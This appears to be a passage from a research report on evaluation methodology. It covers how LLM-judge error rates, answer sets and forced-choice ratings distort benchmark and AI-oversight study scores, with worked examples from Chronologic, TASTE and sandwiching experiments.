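| Names two, and either can earn the point | 50% | 83% |
| Names two, and both must be acceptable | 0% | 17% |

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reprints a grading prompt from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, that contains a rule similar to the stricter one. The rule permits hedging if the response contains the whole key answer and nothing incorrect. The response "4 or 16 November" could fail because of the second date if the key lists only the premiere, but it passes if the key accepts both dates.

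Another option is partial credit for responses that name several candidates. Under the grading form in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), these responses start at 0.25 out of 1, so a respondent who is fairly sure of one answer does better to commit to it. On ambiguous items, though, a grader has to distinguish hedging from a good explanation, such as "It premiered on 4 November and opened in cinemas on 16 November", which names two dates without guessing.

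A grader that accepts any response containing an acceptable answer favors long responses, because each answer added to the set is one more phrase that a long response might happen to include. ASQA's word-matching measure has this weakness.

Respondents can also gain when their own answers are added to the set. When reviewers examine one model's misses, that model gets a point for every answer they accept, while another model benefits only if it gave the same answer. After the first ImageNet review, Vasudevan and colleagues scored a second model, which got 98.1%. They then examined 198 of its predictions that nobody had reviewed, accepted 82 of them, and found a problem with the item in another ten cases. The model's score rose to 98.6%.

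The best human labeller gained much less, going from 97.3% to 97.4% on a sample of 1,000 images. An earlier panel had reviewed that person's answers, but the new reviewers overturned some of that panel's decisions about the model and didn't re-examine the person's rejected answers. On those 1,000 images, the first model led the person by 0.4 points, or about four images, so a few reversals could have erased its lead. The reviewers could have avoided this problem by pooling the misses of all the models and people being compared and judging them before calculating any scores.

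### When the grader makes mistakes

If a model decides which responses are acceptable, its mistakes affect the score just as errors in a written key do. Accepting a wrong answer gives false credit, and rejecting a right one withholds credit that the wider set was meant to give.

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) estimated the rates of both mistakes. In their benchmark, models try to answer 866 questions as English-language writers from 1831 to 1930 might have. For 520 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the model's answer against one from a historical text, without being told which is which. The model passes if the judge prefers its answer or calls a tie.

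For 72 of those questions, the researchers had two valid historical answers. They showed the judge both answers, in each order, and it picked one when it should have called a tie about 8.4% of the time. In real scoring, a model passes if the judge calls a tie or picks the model's answer, so it loses a point only if the judge picks the historical answer. Underwood and colleagues therefore halved the figure and estimated that the judge wrongly rejects 4.2% of valid answers.

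They also paired historical answers with answers that people had labelled wrong. The judge failed to reject 2.7% of these wrong answers. That estimate may be a little low for the benchmark's original questions, because the researchers had already switched to a different scoring method for any question on which the judge failed more than a quarter of the time.

Error rates like these make it possible to correct a score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical statistics. If the grader accepts a share α of wrong responses and rejects a share β of right ones, then

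reported accuracy = (1 − β) × true accuracy + α × (1 − true accuracy)

true accuracy = (reported accuracy − α) / (1 − α − β)

With Chronologic's rates, a model that is right 90% of the time would score 86.5%, and one that is right 10% of the time would score 12.0%. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers cancel out at an accuracy of about 39%. A more lenient grader raises scores over a wider range. In an example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so it overstates any accuracy below 75%. A model that is right 60% of the time would score 66%.

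A grader's overall rate of agreement with people can hide such leniency. If 90% of a model's answers are right, a grader that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also describes this problem. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), model judges at their default setting accepted 62–87% of all answers, including 18–55% of the wrong ones.

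Other graders are too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, compared a model judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers. The judge and the raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the raters accepted 72.0% and the judge only 62.1%. Most of the disagreements were over answers that the raters accepted and the judge rejected, such as correct answers that were not very specific. The grader in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) was too lenient when checking whether responses contained required elements. It marked 10.4% of the missing elements as present, but only 0.1% of the present elements as missing.

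A grader's error rates can also vary with the questions and the respondent. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2% on Chronologic's knowledge and inference questions. If the judge had rejected 4.2% of right answers there, even a perfect model would have averaged only 95.8%, so the judge probably rejected a smaller share for those questions or that model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that error rates measured on one agent can't in general be applied to another, and recommends having people audit a random sample of the work being graded. For a wider answer set, that sample should include both accepted and rejected responses from every model in the comparison.

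## Scoring overseers and model judges against sets of verdicts

An overseer often has only two verdicts to choose from, such as "correct" and "incorrect". If both are defensible, any-match scoring gives every overseer the point, even one that never looks at the work. The same happens with the question of whether "Cheesehead" is derogatory.

### A study with 200 items

Suppose a study asks whether each of 200 computer programs has a serious bug. For 160 of them, only one verdict is defensible. The other 40 have a bug that some competent programmers would call serious and others wouldn't, but the experts who wrote the answer key recorded only one verdict for each. An overseer working alone gives the right verdict on 112 of the 160 clear programs (70%) and matches the key on half of the ambiguous ones.

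The overseer scores (112 + 20)/200 = 66% with a single key and (112 + 40)/200 = 76% with sets. Someone who tossed a coin for every item would average 50% with a single key and 60% with sets.

The researchers then give the overseer an AI assistant, which raises accuracy on the clear items to 80%, or 128 out of 160. The set score becomes (128 + 40)/200 = 84%. It has risen by only 8 points, although the overseer improved by 10 points on the items that have one right verdict. The ambiguous items already earned full marks, so they had no room to improve. If a share q of the items accept both verdicts, then

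measured benefit = (1 − q) × benefit on the clear items

Scoring against sets therefore raises scores and shrinks the measured benefit of assistance. If half the items were ambiguous, a 10-point benefit would look like 5 points.

Scoring against a single key has the same problem. If the assistant doesn't change how often the overseer matches the key on ambiguous items, the single-key score also rises by 8 points, from 66% to 74%. That score is also noisier, because matching the key on an ambiguous item depends on chance. If verdicts are independent and different people work with and without the assistant, a study with single keys needs about a third more items to detect this benefit equally reliably.

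Correcting the set scores for chance gives 0.40 without the assistant and 0.60 with it. The clear items alone give the same figures. With two verdicts, the ambiguous items add the same amount to everyone's score, including a guesser's, and the correction removes it. The set score therefore adds no information about an overseer's skill beyond what the clear items provide.

Accepting more than one verdict on an item loses less information when the judge has more verdicts to choose from. For example, if a judge compares two chatbot replies and may also call a tie, an item that accepts two of the three verdicts still has one wrong answer.

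### Forced choices and response sets

To separate the 160 clear items from the 40 ambiguous ones, the designer has to know which verdicts the experts would accept. Researchers who test model judges usually ask each human rater for one verdict per item and combine the verdicts into a single key. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this forced choice and proposes collecting response sets instead, in which each rater selects every verdict that seems reasonable.

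The comparison between standard forced-choice methods and response sets covered 11 real rating tasks, with nine commercial language models as candidate judges. Judges selected by the forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though the gap was usually smaller.

An earlier version of the paper, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) called *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, sets out a model of how the two kinds of rating are related. Each rater has a stable response set, meaning the verdicts they would consistently endorse if they rated carefully. A lapse of attention can make them report a different set. If the form allows only one verdict, they then have to pick one from the set. In symbols,

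o = F × E × θ

where θ gives the share of raters who hold each stable response set, E the probability of each error, F the probability of picking each verdict from each set, and o the resulting shares of forced choices.

For a yes/no question on which nobody makes errors, this reduces to

share who choose "yes" = a + f × b

where a is the share of raters who accept only "yes", b is the share who accept both answers, and f is the probability that someone who accepts both picks "yes". The table shows three imaginary panels that rate whether a comment is toxic.

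| What the raters would accept | Choose "yes" | Accept "yes" | Accept "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% only "yes", 40% only "no" | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 30% only "yes", 10% only "no", 60% both (half of these pick "yes") | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| 40% only "no", 60% both (all of these pick "yes") | 60% | 60% | 100% |

All three panels produce the same forced choices. In the third, "yes" wins the vote even though every rater considers "no" reasonable and 40% reject "yes".

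Guerdan and colleagues prove that the same problem affects any form with fewer options than there are possible response sets. Even if raters make no errors, their forced choices don't determine how many raters hold each set. Hiring more raters would only make the 60% estimate more precise. For a yes/no question, the designer can fix this by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

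Forced choices give a lower limit on the share of raters who accept "yes", since anyone who picks "yes" accepts it. But they miss raters who accept "toxic" and pick "not toxic", which can make a system's output look less toxic than it is. Suppose a company blocks a comment if at least half of raters would accept the label "toxic". If 40% pick "toxic" and another 20% would accept it but pick "not toxic", the comment should be blocked, but the forced choices put it at 40%, below the cutoff.

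### When the worse judge wins

People and models may choose differently when they consider both verdicts reasonable. Suppose two model judges take the 200-item test. Judge A is right on 144 of the clear items (90%). On the 40 ambiguous items, it always says the bug isn't serious, while the experts always said it was. Judge B is right on 120 of the clear items (75%) but always agrees with the experts on the ambiguous ones.

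Judge A scores 72% against a single key and 92% against sets, while judge B scores 80% against both. With the single key, the designer picks B, even though A is better at finding serious bugs. A scores lower there only because it resolves borderline cases differently from the experts. Guerdan and colleagues identify such differences between people and models as a cause of heavy bias in tests of model judges.

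### Two ways to measure agreement

A designer who has response sets can compare a judge with the raters in several ways. One is to put a verdict in the acceptable-answer set if at least a certain share of raters accepted it, then check whether the judge's verdict is in the set. Guerdan and colleagues call this measure coverage, but it is any-match scoring, because the judge has to give only one of the acceptable verdicts. It is similar to checking a response against the valid response set in Guerdan and colleagues' 2024 paper, except that here the raters' votes determine the set.

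Another is mean squared error, which compares the shares directly. If H_k is the share of raters who accept verdict k, J_k is the share of the judge's repeated responses that accept it, and there are m possible verdicts, then

error = (1/m) Σ (J_k − H_k)²

where the sum runs over all m verdicts and a lower figure is better. The judge has to give response sets as well. The table applies both measures to the second panel above, in which 90% of raters accept "yes" and 70% accept "no". The cutoff for coverage is 50%.

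| Judge's response | Coverage | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts both | 1 | 0.05 |
| Always accepts only "yes" | 1 | 0.25 |
| Always accepts only "no" | 1 | 0.45 |

Coverage gives all three judges full marks. Mean squared error favours the judge that recognises that both verdicts are reasonable, so even an ambiguous item with only two possible verdicts can separate good judges from bad ones. But this measure rewards judges for matching the raters, even when the raters are wrong. If a fifth of raters wrongly accept "no" on a clear item, a judge that always gives the right verdict gets an error of 0.02 instead of 0.

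Coverage is sometimes a better guide than mean squared error. The earlier version of the paper includes a case study of toxic comments for which only forced choices were available, so Guerdan and colleagues tried several assumptions about what the raters would have accepted. They measured how often each judge would agree with the raters on whether to block a comment. When they assumed that few raters who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", coverage picked the better judge. Under one assumption with more such raters, mean squared error did.

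When asked for a response set, a rater who finds the answer "hard to say" may select both verdicts because the question has two readings or because they don't know the answer. For example, someone who can't tell whether a mathematical proof is valid might call both verdicts reasonable, even though only one is correct. In a test of oversight, the form should therefore have a separate "not sure" option, and experts who accept both verdicts should say which reading supports each.

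### When experts disagree about research

The answer key for TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety research proposals, lists a single verdict for each of its 92 pairs of proposals, although experts often disagree about them.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each question's proposals, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

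The key for each pair is one researcher's confident verdict after the discussion, with the two proposals scored at least two points apart. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 verdicts. To estimate how often other experts would agree, Baig and colleagues used scores from the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the key.

These filters raised agreement from 53% for the initial verdicts, barely better than a coin toss, to 68% for verdicts that researchers gave with strong confidence after the discussion. Requiring a gap of two points raised it to 83% for proposals that answered the same question and 79% for those that answered different ones. Averaging two researchers' initial scores didn't help, so the discussion seems to have done more than cancel out random variation.

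The final estimate of 77% is uncertain. Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, and agreement could have ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which surplus pairs they dropped. For most pairs, they also had to combine scores from different people, since the two proposals answered different questions. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

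### Which disagreements justify a second verdict

A designer might turn TASTE's key into sets by accepting both verdicts whenever researchers disagree, but whether that makes sense depends on why they disagree. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model, Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by main cause. The last column applies this report's definition of a defensible reading.

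| Main cause | Share | Does it justify accepting both? |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will work | 23% | No, but the right verdict may be unknown |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility or novelty | 21% | Yes |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | No |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | No |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Perhaps, but rewriting the text would be better |
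| Uncertainty about how well the proposals answered the question | 5% | No, because the instructions said to focus on other qualities |
| Other | 19% | Unclear |

Only about a fifth of the disagreements clearly come from different readings of what makes a proposal better. More than a quarter come from misreading or missing knowledge, and accepting both verdicts in those cases would give credit for a mistake. Where researchers disagree about whether a technique will work, it makes more sense to leave the item out or wait for an experimental result than to count both predictions as right. These shares describe disagreements from the discussions, and the pairs that survived the filters probably include fewer simple misreadings.

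The designer can still calculate how much a generous key would change the scores. Baig and colleagues tested two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and report separate results for pairs where the other researchers agreed with the key and pairs where they didn't. The table converts their percentages into numbers of pairs.

| Majority of the other researchers | Pairs | Fable 5 matches the key | Kimi K3 matches the key |
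|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the key | 63 | 40 | 36 |
| Disagreed with the key | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Split evenly | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Had no clear preference | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 92 | 55 | 54 |

If the designer accepts both verdicts on the 22 pairs where the other researchers disagreed or split, Fable 5's score rises from 60% to 71% and Kimi K3's from 59% to 67%. The score from guessing also rises, from 50% to 62%, so Fable 5's lead over guessing shrinks from 10 points to 9.

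The new 71% can't be compared with the researchers' 77%, which comes from the single key. The designer also can't fix this by rescoring the same researchers, because their votes determined which pairs accept both verdicts, so their majority verdict would match the new key on every pair where they had one. A fair human score would need researchers who had no part in making the sets.

Disagreement among experts doesn't explain most of Fable 5's misses, because 23 of the 37 were on pairs where the other researchers agreed with the key. Fable 5 matched 40 of the 63 verdicts on such pairs, or 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 74%. The real uncertainty is greater because some proposals appear in several pairs.

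### Whose verdict the model has to give

A single key is the right choice if the question is about one person's opinion. TASTE's main test prompted models to predict which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. That question has one right answer, even if every other researcher preferred the other proposal.

Baig and colleagues also ran a version that asked models for their own judgement, for which a set of acceptable answers would make more sense. Fable 5 matched the key 60% of the time in both versions. Anthropic's Opus 5 matched it 51% of the time when predicting the researcher's scores and 62% when giving its own judgement, but that improvement could be chance, since the confidence intervals are about 10 points in either direction. A designer who wants to know whether a model has good judgement should ask for that judgement directly, because a model can predict a researcher's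 scores just by learning their habits. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of earlier scores, the models often relied on simple rules about which techniques a researcher liked.

Instructions can also rule out a verdict that would otherwise be defensible. Models tended to prefer the proposal that better answered the research question, although their instructions said to focus on the content of the ideas instead. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question improved five models' accuracy by an average of 17 points. Without those instructions, it might be reasonable to judge proposals by how well they answer the question. Because the instructions rule out that criterion, a verdict based on it doesn't belong in the set.

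### What an oversight study should report

A study of assistance can report the single-key score, the set score or accuracy on the clear items alone. The table compares two assistants on the 200 programs. The first helps the overseer find serious bugs, while the second only teaches them which borderline bugs the experts tend to call serious.

| Score | No assistant | Assistant that helps find bugs | Assistant that teaches the experts' habits |
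|---|---|---|---|
| Single key, all 200 items | 66% | 74% | 74% |
| Sets, all 200 items | 76% | 84% | 76% |
| Clear items only | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Single key, ambiguous items only | 50% | 50% | 90% |

The single-key score makes the two assistants look equally useful. The set score shows that only the first one helped, and the clear items show by how much. Accuracy on the clear items is therefore the best main result for a study with two verdicts. If the researchers also report the last row and the number of items in each group, readers can calculate the other two scores. The single-key score is still useful for comparison with older studies.

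For some experiments, the choice of score can't change the main conclusion. In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, a model's help raised non-experts' accuracy on MMLU by 18.2 points. Gema and colleagues estimate that about 6.5% of MMLU questions are faulty, so if the help had only turned a mismatch with the answer key into a match on every faulty question, accuracy would have risen by about 6.5 points in a typical sample. We can't assume the choice of score matters as little in experiments on open-ended work, where experts disagree more often.

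Using only the clear items can also mislead, because designers may mistake hard items for ambiguous ones. Suppose 20 of the 160 clear programs have bugs that are hard to find, and the unaided overseer gets only 8 of them right. If the experts disagree about these programs and the designer wrongly classifies them as ambiguous, accuracy on the remaining clear items is 104/140, or 74% instead of 70%. The set score is inflated more, from 76% to 82%, because the overseer now gets full marks on all 20. Both scores would hide the overseer's weakness on the items that are hardest to supervise.

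Experts should therefore classify the items before anyone sees the overseers' verdicts and recheck any they disagree on. In a sandwiching experiment, they could give response sets when they write the expert reference. If one expert has found a bug that the others missed, the experts can correct the reference and keep the item in the clear group.

The researchers can also let overseers answer "depends on what counts as serious". Each of the 200 items then has one right answer, and the 40 ambiguous items test whether the overseer notices the ambiguity. An overseer who always answers "depends" would score only 20%. The researchers should report scores on the clear and ambiguous items separately, since an overseer may be good at finding bugs but poor at recognising borderline cases. Each skill might also need a different kind of assistance.
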